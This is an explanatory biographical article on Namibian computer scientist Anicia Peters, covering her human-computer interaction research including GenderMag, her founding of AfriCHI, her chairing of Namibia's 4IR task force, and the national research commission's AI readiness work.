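# Anicia Peters: from human-computer interaction research to AI policy in Namibia

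## Who is Anicia Peters, and what did she study?

Anicia Peters is a Namibian computer scientist who specialises in human-computer interaction. Since March 2023 she has been chief executive of the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), the statutory body that coordinates and funds research in Namibia. She finished a doctorate in the United States in 2014, and in 2015 she became a dean at the Namibia University of Science and Technology (NUST), a public university in Windhoek formerly called the Polytechnic of Namibia. In 2020 she moved to the University of Namibia (UNAM), the country's other public university, as pro-vice-chancellor for research, innovation and development. In 2021 and 2022 she chaired a presidential task force on AI and related technologies. *Anicia Peters*, a biography from the Global Research Council, an association of research funders, lists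 her as the incoming chair, for 2027, of an alliance of science-funding bodies in sub-Saharan Africa.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computing systems and how to design those systems for them. For example, if a cash machine pays out before it returns the card, some customers walk off without the card because they already have the money they came for, even though the machine hasn't malfunctioned. A designer who anticipates this makes the machine return the card first. Much of HCI consists of finding such mismatches between how a system is designed and how people behave, by watching people at work, questioning them or reasoning through a task step by step.

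### Education and early work

Peters earned a National Diploma and a Bachelor of Technology at the Polytechnic of Namibia. According to ICISET 2022's *Prof. Anicia Peters*, a biography on a NUST conference site, both were in Business Computing and she passed both cum laude. Malone, in *Anicia Peters*, a profile in a series on women in interaction design, gives the subject of her bachelor's degree as Information Technology. Business Computing is probably right, since the NUST page names each qualification separately. However, that page is not an official academic record, and its stray footnote numbers suggest that someone copied the text from elsewhere. The confusion may come from an award Peters won, along with the Rector's Medal, as the polytechnic's best graduate in information technology.

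She lectured in the polytechnic's software engineering department and worked for the government on integrated financial management systems, which ministries use to budget, make payments and keep accounts. According to the Global Research Council, she also developed e-health systems with the World Health Organization.

Peters earned a master's degree and then, in 2014, a PhD from Iowa State University, both in human-computer interaction. A Fulbright International Science and Technology Award helped pay for her studies, as did a Schlumberger Faculty for the Future fellowship, which supports women from developing countries in science and engineering. She won a Google Anita Borg scholarship, for women in computing, in 2012 and two Boeing awards for her conference papers in 2013. Iowa State also gave her a Research Excellence Award for her doctorate. She interned in Silicon Valley as a user-experience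 researcher at Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software. She then took a postdoctoral post at Oregon State University under Margaret Burnett, a founder of end-user software engineering. That field deals with programming done by people who are not professional programmers, such as writing spreadsheet formulas.

Her publications from these years cover varied topics. Exaly's *Anicia Peters* (2024), an automatically compiled publication list, starts in 2011 with a paper on whether digital signs help consumers eat more healthily, and continues with marketing avatars, work-life balance and virtual training for assembly work. Two lines of research are most relevant to her later work: a comparison of Facebook users in Namibia and the United States, and a method for finding software features that serve some people worse than others.

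### Facebook in Namibia and the United States

Researchers often divide cultures into collectivistic ones, where people see themselves first as members of a family or community, and individualistic ones, where they see themselves first as separate people. A review of the literature on Facebook had recommended comparing the two. Namibia and the United States seemed suited to this comparison because scholars generally place Namibia near the collectivistic end of the scale and the United States near the individualistic end.

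Peters, Oren and Bidwell (2012), in *Namibian and American cultural orientations toward facebook*, reported early results from three groups: Americans, Namibians, and Namibians living abroad. The third group makes the design more informative than a plain two-country comparison would be, since expatriates share an upbringing with Namibians at home but not their surroundings. The researchers found five areas in which the groups differed:

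- why people had joined Facebook
- how they regarded their connections there
- how they presented themselves and shared photographs
- how they communicated about death, religion and politics
- what they understood by privacy

They also gave all three groups a Collectivism Scale, a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person leans towards the group, and found no statistical difference in the scores. If collectivism explains why Namibians use Facebook differently, as the theory that prompted the study held, Namibian users should have scored higher. The scale may miss what matters, Namibians who were on Facebook by 2012 may have been less collectivistic than their compatriots, or the small exploratory study may have failed to detect a real difference. Whatever the reason, the researchers had found differences in behaviour that Namibia's standard label as a collectivist country did not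 account for.

Three years later, Peters, Winschiers-Theophilus and Mennecke (2015) published a fuller study, *Cultural influences on Facebook practices*, which used online surveys and focus groups with undergraduates in Namibia and the United States. The questions covered motives for using Facebook, friendship, privacy and trust, and how students dealt online with relationships, births, deaths, religion and politics. More of the Namibian students continued to post openly, which the researchers connected with the importance of family and community in Namibia. The American students were increasingly censoring themselves. In both countries, students had adapted Facebook to customs they already followed offline.

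The American students also showed what Peters and colleagues call an "expressive privacy paradox". In the ordinary privacy paradox, people say they care about privacy but disclose a great deal. Facebook users can protect their privacy by using the settings to limit who sees a post, or by not writing the post at all. The American students were generally less concerned with updating their settings, yet they censored what they wrote. A company that judged its users' concern for privacy by how often they opened the settings page would therefore underestimate it.

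The study's participants were undergraduates, who are young and educated and, especially in Namibia, more likely than most people to live in a town and have an internet connection, so the results are weak evidence about older or rural Namibians. Surveys and focus groups also record only what people report about themselves. American students described growing more cautious, but nobody had compared their old posts with their new ones. A difference between the two groups of students also does not establish that culture caused it. Facebook began at American universities, and American students may have had longer to learn the consequences of a careless post.

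### GenderMag

At Oregon State, Peters joined a project that Burnett's group had started in 2012. A product manager at a company whose software helps clinicians adjust hearing aids had written to the researchers for help, because his product could succeed only if it also worked well for women. The researchers realised that a decade of studies on gender and software had produced nothing that an ordinary developer could apply. They drafted a method and watched the company try it that summer. The staff found three problems in the first task, even though the researchers had meant it as a simple warm-up, and then found six and twelve in two harder tasks.

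The result was GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier. Peters wrote the main paper, *GenderMag* (Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016), with seven others. She is second of four authors on *Finding Gender-Inclusiveness Software Issues with GenderMag* (Burnett, Peters and colleagues, 2016), which covers the method's first field test. The two papers account for 202 of the 664 citations that Exaly counted for her work by February 2024.

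GenderMag is based on five "facets", or ways people differ when they solve problems with software. Men and women differ on average in each facet. Averages rarely help a developer picture a user, so the researchers built the facets into four invented users, or personas. Tim has the facet values most common among men. Abby has values that are common among women and furthest from Tim's. Patricia and Patrick differ only in gender, and their values fall between Tim's and Abby's.

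| Facet | Abby | Patricia and Patrick | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Wants what the software can accomplish | Same as Abby | Enjoys technology for its own sake |
| Information processing | Gathers fairly complete information before acting | Same as Abby | Follows the first promising lead, and backtracks if necessary |
| Confidence with computers | Low | Medium | High |
| Attitude to risk | Averse | Averse | Tolerant |
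| Trying out unfamiliar features | Avoids it | Does it, and reflects while doing so | Likes it, sometimes to excess |

All four have the same job and are equally skilled in mathematics and in the technology they use regularly. The differences between them are based on averages, and men and women overlap a good deal. In one of the studies behind the motivation facet, about two-thirds of the men and about a third of the women enjoyed exploring next-generation technology.

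A team that wants to check its software picks a persona and adapts her job and background to its real customers, leaving the facets alone. It then chooses a task and writes down the correct sequence of subgoals and actions. The rest is a version of the cognitive walkthrough, an older technique in which evaluators go through a task as a first-time user would meet it. At each point the team answers one of these questions and gives its reasons, with the persona's facets in view:

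- Will Abby have formed this subgoal as a step towards her overall goal?
- Will she know what to do at this step?
- If she does the right thing, will she know that she did, and that she is making progress?

A "no" or a "maybe" marks a possible problem. It counts as a gender-inclusiveness issue only if the team used at least one facet to identify it. A button that everyone would miss because it is off the screen is an ordinary usability problem.

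*GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women* (Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team applied the method at Google to a tool in which engineers check one another's code before it enters the company's products. Reviewers could comment on a colleague's code or propose a correction directly with a feature named Suggest Edit. To suggest an edit, they had to open the file on a separate page, find a small pencil icon next to the file name, make the change and press "Save". The team considered these steps from the perspective of Abi, as the persona's name is now spelled. Abi might not know what to do, because the icon was small and appeared in only one of two views. A user with low confidence or a dislike of risk might assume the feature was uncommon and leave it alone. She might also hesitate to press "Save", since the word could mean that the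 change would become permanent or go to the author at once. The designers added a labelled button to both views, as prominent as the comment button, and renamed the "Save" button "Save suggestion".

### The 2016 field study

Burnett, Peters and colleagues observed four teams examining their own products at three American organisations: a state government agency and two multinational technology companies. The agency's software was about ten years old and helped operators collect travel information for the public. One company was building a tool to help developers choose a machine-learning algorithm, and the other had a mobile app for delivering documents. Sessions usually took about two hours.

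The teams evaluated 99 steps (subgoals and actions) and found problems at 55 of them, including 25 that they identified using a facet. The paper's headline figure, that a quarter of the software features had gender-inclusiveness issues, comes from those 25 of the 99 steps, although the teams counted steps rather than features, and one feature may involve several steps.

Results varied widely around the average. The agency's two teams evaluated the same software, though on different tasks, and one found gender-inclusiveness issues at 14 per cent of its steps while the other found them at 56 per cent. The first team had attended because its supervisor required it to. It used an early version of the method that did not specify that Abby was new to the software, so the team imagined she had been on the job for six months and assumed that training would have resolved most difficulties. The second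 team knew the operators, nearly all of them women, and at first mistook Abby for one of them. The results evidently depend heavily on who does the evaluating and how well they know the users.

Some of the teams acted on what they found. The machine-learning team fixed three issues within two weeks, and the app team persuaded the original designers to fix three more. The agency's teams thought four issues were worth investigating, but their software was old and several groups shared decisions about it. One developer doubted that anyone blames herself when software goes wrong, so he asked his wife, who said that she does.

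Both the researchers and the participants worried about stereotyping. After a session, a member of the app team overheard colleagues saying, in her paraphrase, "Today I learned that women are this and women are like that." The method could do harm if engineers learned stereotypes from it. As a safeguard, the researchers had already begun work on Patricia and Patrick, two personas of different gender with identical habits, to show that the habits are what matter. They considered removing gender from the personas altogether but decided against it because an earlier experiment had shown that most people who read the neutral word "user" picture a man. Evaluators using the method consider only problem-solving styles, not gender, as *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) explains.

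The field study shows that working developers can use GenderMag and that they believe much of what they find with it. It does not show whether women have trouble more often than men at the 25 steps, because the researchers did not test the software on users. They cite a survey that puts false alarms in cognitive walkthroughs at roughly 5 to 10 per cent, but that figure covers usability problems in general and does not measure whom the problems affect. No comparison group inspected the same tasks with an ordinary walkthrough, so it is hard to tell how much the personas helped and how much of the benefit came from spending two hours inspecting the software.

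### Later tests of the method

Other researchers took up these questions after Peters had returned to Namibia, and she did not co-write the studies described below. In *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design*, Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had 20 academics and students use two versions of a search engine, one from before a GenderMag redesign and one from after it. With the original, women failed at tasks twice as often as men. With the new version, both groups did better and the gap disappeared. The sample was small for such a clear result, but the study at least provided direct evidence from users.

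The Google study is much larger. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used records of tens of thousands of employees to measure how many review comments a person wrote before first using Suggest Edit. Some people had not yet used it when the records ended, and leaving them out would have distorted the result, so the researchers used survival analysis, a method used in medicine to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They compared newcomers to the old version with newcomers to the new one over two 34-month periods, adjusting for job role and seniority. Women had been slower than men to discover the old feature. After the redesign, both women and men were 2.4 times as likely to discover it at any given point as men had been before.

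This is the best evidence for GenderMag so far, partly because nearly all the earlier evaluations came from Oregon State, where the method originated. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and Google was rewriting the tool's whole interface at the time. A larger, labeled button would probably help anyone, and the team also found the hidden icon using the Tim persona. However, the team predicted a gender gap from the facets and then found one in the data, which is harder to explain without GenderMag.

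In a leaflet, the GenderMag project (2020) reported that 17 teams had found gender biases in 12 to 100 per cent of their software, with an average of 32 per cent. That average is somewhat above the figure from the first field study. In January 2026, the project's website listed 72 countries on its map of the method's reach. Inclusive design methods have since multiplied, and *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag* (2026) presents a single tool to support many of them.

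Researchers have also applied the method to AI products. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) examine whether people with different problem-solving styles can use what an AI system shows them, rather than biased training data. Three product teams, two of them working on tools for wine growers, found 83 such problems, and their fixes addressed 47. The most common type, with 27 cases, was output that the persona would struggle to interpret. One of the farming teams had drawn graphs of soil moisture without making clear that they could help a grower decide when to irrigate. Abi, who dislikes spending time on something that may not be useful, would have had no reason to look at them, so the team added a box prompting growers to click to see when and how much to water.

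## What did she build as a university leader, and how did that lead to AI?

Peters returned to Namibia in 2015 to become executive dean of the Faculty of Computing and Informatics at NUST. Malone describes her as the first Namibian to be a dean there. According to WSA, which gives awards for digital projects, her research in these years covered social media, gender, unemployed young people and e-government (public services delivered online). She was also vice-chair of the board of the Namibia Qualifications Authority and a member of the Namibia Council for Higher Education, so she had a say in education policy beyond her faculty.

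She started the Namibia Women in Computing conference, first held in early 2016, and three local chapters of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists. One of the chapters belongs to ACM-W, the society's network for women. *Scientific Committee*, a conference page from South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), also calls her a co-founder of the India-Namibia Centre of Excellence in Information Technology at NUST.

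Peters's difficulty in teaching HCI was that it had no settled place in universities. Peters and four co-authors, whom Malone quotes, observed that some universities offer it as an elective for engineers, others as a branch of information technology, and others as an interdisciplinary degree that no department owns. At NUST, her faculty put it into the core curriculum through courses such as design thinking, a way of solving problems that begins with studying the people who have them.

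### AfriCHI

Peters also founded the African Human-Computer Interaction Conference (AfriCHI) and co-chaired its first meeting, in Nairobi in November 2016. She wanted to address how few Africans were researchers and practitioners in the field, according to *Challenges and Paradoxes in Decolonising HCI*, a paper she co-wrote (Lazem, Giglitto and colleagues, 2021). The paper connects this aim with her knowledge of Namibia's colonial history, including the genocide of indigenous people under German rule.

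The founders also thought that mainstream conferences put African researchers at a disadvantage with strict deadlines, rigid word limits and a standard layout for papers and slides. AfriCHI therefore encouraged oral and multimedia presentations and provided interpreters for local languages in some workshops. Community elders presented their own design work, and panels sat in circles so that nobody stood out as the expert. Many people organised AfriCHI with Peters, and Lazem and colleagues approached 45 committee members from the first two conferences alone.

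AfriCHI held its second conference in Namibia in 2018, with Peters as special adviser, and its fifth in Cairo in November 2025. A strict two-year schedule would have put the fifth in 2024, so it was only a year late, which is a good record for a young conference that has to find a new host each time.

It may not have changed who writes about African users. In *Who Speaks for African HCI?*, Elmimouni, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) collected 268 peer-reviewed papers from 2014 to 2024. They counted each author of each paper as one contribution, 1,091 in all, and recorded where the author's institution was and where the paper appeared. Institutions outside Africa supplied 65 per cent of the contributions. The African share came mainly from Namibia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. African institutions regularly supplied the majority at AfriCHI and at ICTD, a conference on information technology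 and development, but rarely more than 30 per cent at mainstream HCI conferences.

AfriCHI thus gave researchers at African universities a conference where they are usually the majority, but the older conferences, which count for more in an academic career, remain mostly closed or unattractive to them. Namibia, with only about 2.6 million people, appears on the same short list as Nigeria. Peters's faculty is probably part of the reason, though the study did not test that.

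The count goes by institution, so a Namibian doctoral student in Iowa, as Peters once was, counts as non-African and a European professor in Windhoek counts as African. It also doesn't measure AfriCHI's effect, because without the conference some of the papers published there might have appeared elsewhere and others might never have been written.

### The paradoxes of decolonising HCI

Lazem and colleagues examined how researchers in Africa and the Arab world who want to reduce Western dominance in HCI still depend on Western funders, journals and partners, a problem that no new conference could remove. They use "Western" to mean a system of knowledge that grew up in European and American universities and that people anywhere can adopt. They object to Western methods only when researchers apply them without asking who chose them and whom they serve.

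The six authors drew on the literature, their own experience and an anonymous online survey of people who had organised AfriCHI or the events of ArabHCI, a similar network for the Arab world. They wanted to involve the participants more closely but judged the subject too sensitive. Twenty people replied, 17 of them from AfriCHI, and 12 of those 17 replied only after someone they knew sent them a personal message.

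All but one of the respondents had heard the word "decolonisation". The survey was meant to ask those who knew the word about decolonisation, and anyone who did not about "putting emphasis on local knowledge". A design fault let people answer both sets of questions, which turned out to be informative. For example, one respondent did not want anyone to impose a decolonisation lens on all African research, but thought that research emphasising local knowledge needed active support.

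The authors drew what they call the terminology paradox from this material. Researchers who talk of decolonisation risk seeming to accuse Western colleagues of colonialism. The word also has no equivalent, as far as the authors know, in the dominant African languages or in Arabic. But researchers who avoid it have to raise the same concerns within frameworks that Western academics devised.

The ethical paradox is about money and recognition. Two of the paper's co-authors had worked on an internationally funded project to preserve the songs, poems and oral traditions of Egyptian Bedouins. The project aimed to put local designers in charge, but the designers said the funders and academics held the power. Publishing raises the same problem. Academics need Western journals to advance their careers, Western reviewers judge local knowledge by their own norms, and the published article may be behind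 a paywall that local institutions can't afford.

Lazem and colleagues call it "micro-colonisation" when local researchers regard colonialism as finished and then repeat its habits among their own people. One respondent, who worked on AI, thought the issue irrelevant because AI "is the same everywhere". Lazem and colleagues disagreed. They pointed out that the internet text used to train AI models is skewed towards Western content, so the models may serve speakers of less common languages badly. Systems that personalise content also tend to assume that each device has one private user, which is untrue for many women in poorer countries.

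They advise researchers to discuss power openly with their partners, and universities to review the terms of their international collaborations. They also recommend that conferences guide reviewers on judging local work, and that communities help set curricula and research topics. They do not explain how designers should involve marginalised people in designing technology, which is the question a practitioner would most want answered.

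Twenty replies, nearly all from conference organisers, reveal little about what African or Arab researchers in general believe. The micro-colonisation paradox is hard to disprove, because the authors treat doubts about decolonisation as a symptom of the problem. Their reply about AI is easier to test, since anyone can check which languages a training set contains or whether a family shares a phone.

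### The 2020 column

A year before that paper, Peters had presented AI mainly as an opportunity for HCI. In a column for the ACM magazine *Interactions*, which Malone quotes, she wrote that HCI was less well known than a decade earlier and that its graduates ended up unemployed because employers did not recognise its value. She proposed to "jump on the 4th Industrial Revolution bandwagon" and build HCI into new courses on AI, machine learning, data science and cybersecurity. Her faculty was already developing such courses.

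Peters was candid in using the word "bandwagon", and she also called the new programmes "hyped". She evidently saw that money and students were moving towards AI and wanted her own subject to move with them. A better argument for combining the two is that people who build AI systems need to know how people use them, as the shared-phone example shows.

### The University of Namibia

When Peters took up her post at UNAM in June 2020, she became responsible for research well outside computing. The largest new subject was green hydrogen, a fuel made by splitting water with renewable electricity, which the government hoped would become a major industry. She co-established a green hydrogen research institute at the university. According to HSRC's page, she also served on the first national technical committee on the subject, under the Office of the President, in 2021 and 2022.

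Peters's own projects were turning towards AI. Diergaardt's newspaper profile, *Leader in information technology*, reports that she won two Google grants, in 2020 and 2021. One was an Award for Inclusion Research, and the other was for responsible AI development suited to African conditions in start-ups. She planned to develop AI for agriculture and hold a hackathon for farming technology.

By then she also had some experience of government. She had begun as an occasional adviser to ministers and organisations, "one of the background people", she told Diergaardt, and was surprised when President Hage Geingob chose her in 2021 to chair a task force.

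### The 4IR Task Force

The term "Fourth Industrial Revolution", or 4IR, comes from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. It covers AI, robotics, 3-D printing, blockchain and other technologies that he thought were blurring the lines between the physical, digital and biological worlds. Namibia's task force treated AI as the dominant technology among them.

According to the letter of appointment, quoted in Kasuto's *Geingob appoints 4IR Task Force*, the task force was to assess how ready Namibia was for the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, recommend a coherent framework of policy and law, and help the government use the technologies for employment and development. It had one year, from 1 July 2021, and its members were unpaid.

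Peters chaired a group that included her superior at UNAM, vice-chancellor Kenneth Matengu, and two other vice-chancellors, Erold Naomab of NUST and Tshilidzi Marwala of the University of Johannesburg. Marwala had written a book on the Fourth Industrial Revolution from an African perspective, according to *4IR task force gets down to business*, a report in the state-owned newspaper New Era. The other members were Grace Hamauka of the central bank, Dino Balloti of the national investment board, Nashilongo Gervasius of the Internet Society of Namibia, and Martyn Davies of the accounting firm Deloitte.

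The members divided the work into six streams: infrastructure and data, jobs and skills, industry and start-ups, law and policy, research, and the core technologies. Their final report, *4IR as an Enabler of Green and Inclusive Industrialisation* (Task Force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, 2022), describes a process familiar from HCI research. The task force used design thinking, the approach Peters's faculty had taught at NUST. It first held focus groups and interviews to learn what troubled people, then defined the problems, discussed possible solutions with those affected, compared Namibia with other countries, and took its findings back to the participants. It consulted about 660 people from more than 160 organisations, and a conference in June 2022 drew about 400 more.

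This approach revealed, for example, that Namibians who sold apps, music or films through international platforms could not withdraw their PayPal earnings at home. They had to travel to South Africa to open an account, often with a bank that also had branches in Namibia, and collect the money there. Covid lockdowns then stopped them from travelling. An international index might give Namibia a low score for e-commerce, but it would not explain this problem. The task force brought together the central bank, the payments association and the commercial banks but could not solve it.

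It also ran an online survey, which drew 514 responses, 319 of them from companies. About 10 per cent of those companies used AI. The true figure for Namibian businesses was probably lower, because only about half the population used the internet, and a survey about technology attracts people who are interested in it. The most common obstacle was a lack of capital, followed by a lack of knowledge about what the technologies could do.

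To compare Namibia with other countries, the task force applied a World Economic Forum scale for readiness for future manufacturing. It has two parts, each out of 10. Namibia's "structure of production" score combined 3.9 for the complexity of its economy, with a weight of 60 per cent, and 1.6 for the scale of its manufacturing, with a weight of 40 per cent:

0.6 × 3.9 + 0.4 × 1.6 ≈ 3.0

Namibia scored 3.9 on the "drivers of production", such as skills, institutions and trade. These results put it in the least ready category, along with every other African country assessed. It ranked behind South Africa and Botswana but ahead of Kenya and Nigeria. The ranking deserves little weight, since the task force compared Namibian data from 2022 with data from 2018 for the other countries.

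Peters had complained of poor data from the start. When she presented the interim report in November 2021, she told Geingob that the country's lack of accurate data made the work very hard, according to New Era's *Unreliable data challenges 4IR task force*. A dozen or more ministries and agencies kept separate databases that could not exchange information. The Prime Minister's office, two ministries and the communications regulator shared responsibility for technology, and all were unsure where their duties ended.

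Many of the task force's 13 recommendations addressed this disorder. It wanted a national 4IR commission to carry out a single strategy, and a national data centre. It called for education reform from the first year of school, including coding, and for research spending of at least 1 per cent of national income, up from 0.35 per cent in 2014. It also recommended that parliament consider an AI law and speed up bills on data protection and cybercrime. The remaining recommendations covered infrastructure, the future of work, cybersecurity, finance, trade and online government services.

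The report was more cautious about jobs than Peters, its chair. In an interview for *4IR Task Force completes Namibia readiness report* (2022), an article in the Namibian business newspaper The Brief, she dismissed fears of higher unemployment, arguing that people would have to design, build, operate and maintain the new systems. The report advised the labour ministry to consider protecting some manual jobs from full automation until workers had time to retrain. Both positions can be right in the long run, but workers who lose their jobs to machines may not be the ones hired to maintain them.

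### The proposed AI institute

The last recommendation was for a National AI Institute, with four main tasks:

- coordinate AI research and development
- help government and business develop and use trustworthy AI
- prepare workers for AI across the economy
- make sure that each government agency's work on AI informs the others'

The footnote to this list cites the Federal Register, the official journal of the United States government. Borrowing from it was consistent with the 2021 paper's view that Western models are acceptable if people adapt them. The task force added local aims, recommending that the institute work on national problems, support the green hydrogen industry, and ensure that AI is ethical and inclusive and reflects "Namibian values". However, the recommendation doesn't define those values or explain how the institute would check that a system reflects them.

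The institute would report to the Prime Minister's office, borrow some of its staff from universities, companies and ministries, and begin with sectors such as education, energy, health and agriculture. The task force also wanted it to support itself eventually by selling AI products and services at home and abroad. That could conflict with its duty to oversee all AI initiatives in the country, because it would have a financial reason to be lenient with its own products and those of its customers. The recommendation includes neither a budget nor a starting date.

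Peters handed the report to Geingob on 22 August 2022, according to The Brief's *4IR Task Force hands over Namibia readiness report to Geingob* (2022), and it then went to Cabinet. She had already warned that it would not stay relevant for long and that Cabinet would decide when to act on it. A month later, Geingob announced that the government was developing the national strategy, as The Brief's *Namibia develops consolidated national 4IR strategy* (2022) reports.

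Other parts moved slowly. The Brief reported that I-Ben Nashandi, the senior official in the Prime Minister's office, later called for urgent action on the recommendations, when the data centre still had no feasibility study. In December 2026 The Brief reported that the data protection bill would advance in Parliament in February 2027, more than four years after the task force had asked for quick action.

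The report had named four bodies to take charge of the AI institute: the Prime Minister's office, the ministries for higher education and for information technology, and the NCRST. In March 2023 Peters became chief executive of the NCRST, which opened the institute in September 2026.

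## What has the commission done about AI under her?

Peters moved from a temporary task force to a permanent body with its own staff and research fund. The Brief's *Prof Anicia Peters appointed NCRST CEO* (2022) reported her appointment on 16 December 2022, about three months before she took office. The commission's chief executives serve five-year terms, so her first should end in early 2028. The commission may then reappoint her.

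### What the commission and its chief executive can decide

The commission's powers come from the Parliament of Namibia's *Research, Science and Technology Act, 2004*, which took effect in November 2011 and does not mention AI. Under the act, the commission is a board that must meet at least four times a year. Its members include one nominee each from the President, the law society and the head of the national planning agency, as well as six people with relevant expertise selected by the science minister.

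The board draws up a national research programme, normally every three years. It awards grants and bursaries, and advises the minister, the President and Parliament. It also registers research institutes, and an institute that does research in Namibia without registering commits an offence. The commission therefore has some control over who does AI research. But the Act does not let it license AI products or forbid a bank or a ministry to use them, so it can only recommend changes to the law.

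The government also closely controls the commission. Cabinet must approve its research programme and annual budget, and the President can give it general policy directives, which it must follow. The science minister, with the finance minister's agreement, must approve donations from abroad to its research fund, which matters for AI work that relies partly on foreign partners.

The chief executive runs the office day to day, supervises the staff and answers for the fund's accounts. She normally attends board meetings and can speak but not vote. If Peters wanted to pay a team to build speech recognition for Oshiwambo, a widely spoken Namibian language, her staff could prepare the proposal and she could argue for it, but the board would decide. The expense would also have to fit the budget that Cabinet had approved. The board may delegate any of its powers to her in writing and take them back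 at any time, so in practice she may decide more than this.

### The readiness assessment

The commission's best-documented AI project under Peters is an assessment of how prepared Namibia is to use and govern AI. The assessment followed a method designed to accompany UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles adopted in 2021 by the 193 member states of the United Nations body for education, science and culture. Namibia was involved in this effort before Peters arrived at the commission, co-hosting a UNESCO forum in Windhoek in 2022 where ministers from southern Africa called for data protection laws, better internet access and AI that reflects local values. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes both the forum and the assessment.

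Accounts differ on who did the work. According to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), the commission produced the report in collaboration with UNESCO and with support from the Japanese government. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, the public broadcaster, reported that UNESCO carried out the project in collaboration with the commission. The education ministry was also a partner. The commission can fairly claim a large share of the local work, but the method and some of the support came from others.

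The report drew on a survey, official statistics and contributions from an AI working group that the commission had set up. The survey was under way in April 2024 (Kadhila, 2024, *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia*). The main findings fall roughly under the five dimensions of UNESCO's method, as follows.

| Dimension | Main findings for Namibia |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | No law on AI and no rules for buying AI systems; data protection and cybercrime bills not yet passed |
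| Social and cultural | Unequal access by gender, place, income and disability; low public awareness of AI |
| Scientific and educational | Little expertise in AI; a third of schools without internet access |
| Economic | Promising uses in health, farming and mining, but few AI businesses and little support for start-ups |
| Technical and infrastructural | Weak rural broadband; a shortage of well-organised data |

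In 2023, 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools, or 65.4 per cent, had an internet connection. *From Remote Schools*, by Giga, a United Nations project to connect schools, gives another ministry count of 1,300 schools online and 671 offline, which is nearly the same share. Neither count covers how fast the connections are, or whether pupils can use them or only the school office can.

A lack of mobile coverage explains only part of the problem. Peters and two colleagues later put 3G coverage at 92.7 per cent and the share of the population using the internet at 64.4 per cent. If the coverage figure also refers to people rather than land, more than a quarter of Namibians have coverage but do not use the internet. Building more masts would not help people who have no phone or no electricity to charge one.

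The assessment also found that several public bodies had unclear and overlapping duties. The information and communication technology (ICT) ministry handles digital policy and oversees the communications regulator, while the education ministry is responsible for innovation. The Prime Minister's office manages the government's own data and computing, and the commission oversees science. The 4IR Task Force had complained about much the same arrangement three years earlier.

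In *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*, van der Walt reports recommendations that include updating the national gender policy to reflect digital life and including indigenous languages in AI planning. These are close to Peters's earlier research on whom software serves badly, although that does not show that she wrote them.

Peters presented the assessment abroad before the government launched it in Namibia. *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness* (Kadhila, 2025) reports that she took it to UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok, held from 24 to 27 June 2025. There she described Namibia's progress in following UNESCO's principles and its commitment to transparency, inclusiveness, accountability and human rights.

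The launch in Windhoek followed on 11 August, according to *NCRST Readiness Assessment Report reveals lack of AI regulatory framework* (2025), from the national news agency, NAMPA. The deputy education minister, Dino Balloti, apparently the same man who had served on Peters's task force, read a speech on behalf of the minister, Sanet Steenkamp. Shalihaxwe's *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall* reports that Steenkamp warned in the speech that Namibia had no national AI strategy or policy, and that the lack of rules raised the risk of unchecked experiments, biased algorithms and harm to vulnerable people.

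Simeon Hamukoshi, who coordinates the commission's strategic projects, was more optimistic when he presented the findings. He described Namibia as almost ready for AI, according to Gaiseb's *Namibia assesses AI readiness*. Steenkamp's speech was closer to the evidence than this description, which is hard to reconcile with a report that found no strategy, no AI rules and a third of schools offline.

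### The working group and the grants

Peters, Hamukoshi and their colleague Sebrinah Van Rooyen describe what the commission was doing in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (2026). The chapter appears in *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI*, published by the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies. All three write as officials about their own employer, so the chapter is a good source for the commission's plans and a weaker one for how well it has performed.

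The AI working group is the centre of the arrangement they describe. It brings together people from different sectors, contributed to the readiness assessment and is drafting the national AI strategy. Specialist committees advise it, including these three:

- The science and research committee advises on AI research, encourages work across disciplines and helps develop the research workforce.
- The data committee deals with data and high-performance computing centres.
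- The skills committee promotes training.

The group has also recruited experts for these committees. In a country with few AI specialists, just knowing who they are and having them meet is useful. But an advisory committee can't make a ministry share its data or pay for a computing centre, and the ministries' separate databases were among the problems that hampered the task force.

The account of research grants is less convincing. Peters and colleagues present several awards as evidence of a commitment to AI. One went to a project on food security and "emerging technologies" led by Percy Chimwamurombe at NUST. Others supported climate-smart agriculture, space science and the management of indigenous knowledge. One of the larger grants, those above N$1 million, went to a project at UNAM to process indigenous foods and bring them to market. Some of these projects may use AI, but their descriptions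 don't show it. The clearest case of AI funding is a set of projects on tools for detecting disease early, which the commission funded through a programme for African science councils. Without a breakdown, the grants are better evidence of support for applied science than of spending on AI.

The commission is also running UNESCO-funded projects to add coding and AI to school curricula. The government's development plan for 2025 to 2031 supports such work and calls for AI training for teachers and pupils. It also calls for an AI research centre and an overhaul of the commission, which suggests planners did not think the commission strong enough for the job.

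Peters and colleagues end by listing Namibia's next steps, which were to finish its AI strategy, establish the institute, pass laws on data protection and cybersecurity, prepare good data sets, secure computing power and extend training across the country. They defend the slow pace as a "foundation-first strategy", arguing that AI projects will last only if the country first has the institutions, skilled people, data and money to sustain them. But they concede that Namibia must now move faster.

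### Amugongo's criticism

Lameck Mbangula Amugongo, an AI specialist and ethics adviser based in Europe, had criticized this approach three days after the launch. His article *AI is more than a readiness assessment report* (Amugongo, 2025), published in The Brief and The Namibian, called the assessment well-meant but unoriginal because it repeated the task force's calls for an AI institute, digital skills, better infrastructure and ethical rules.

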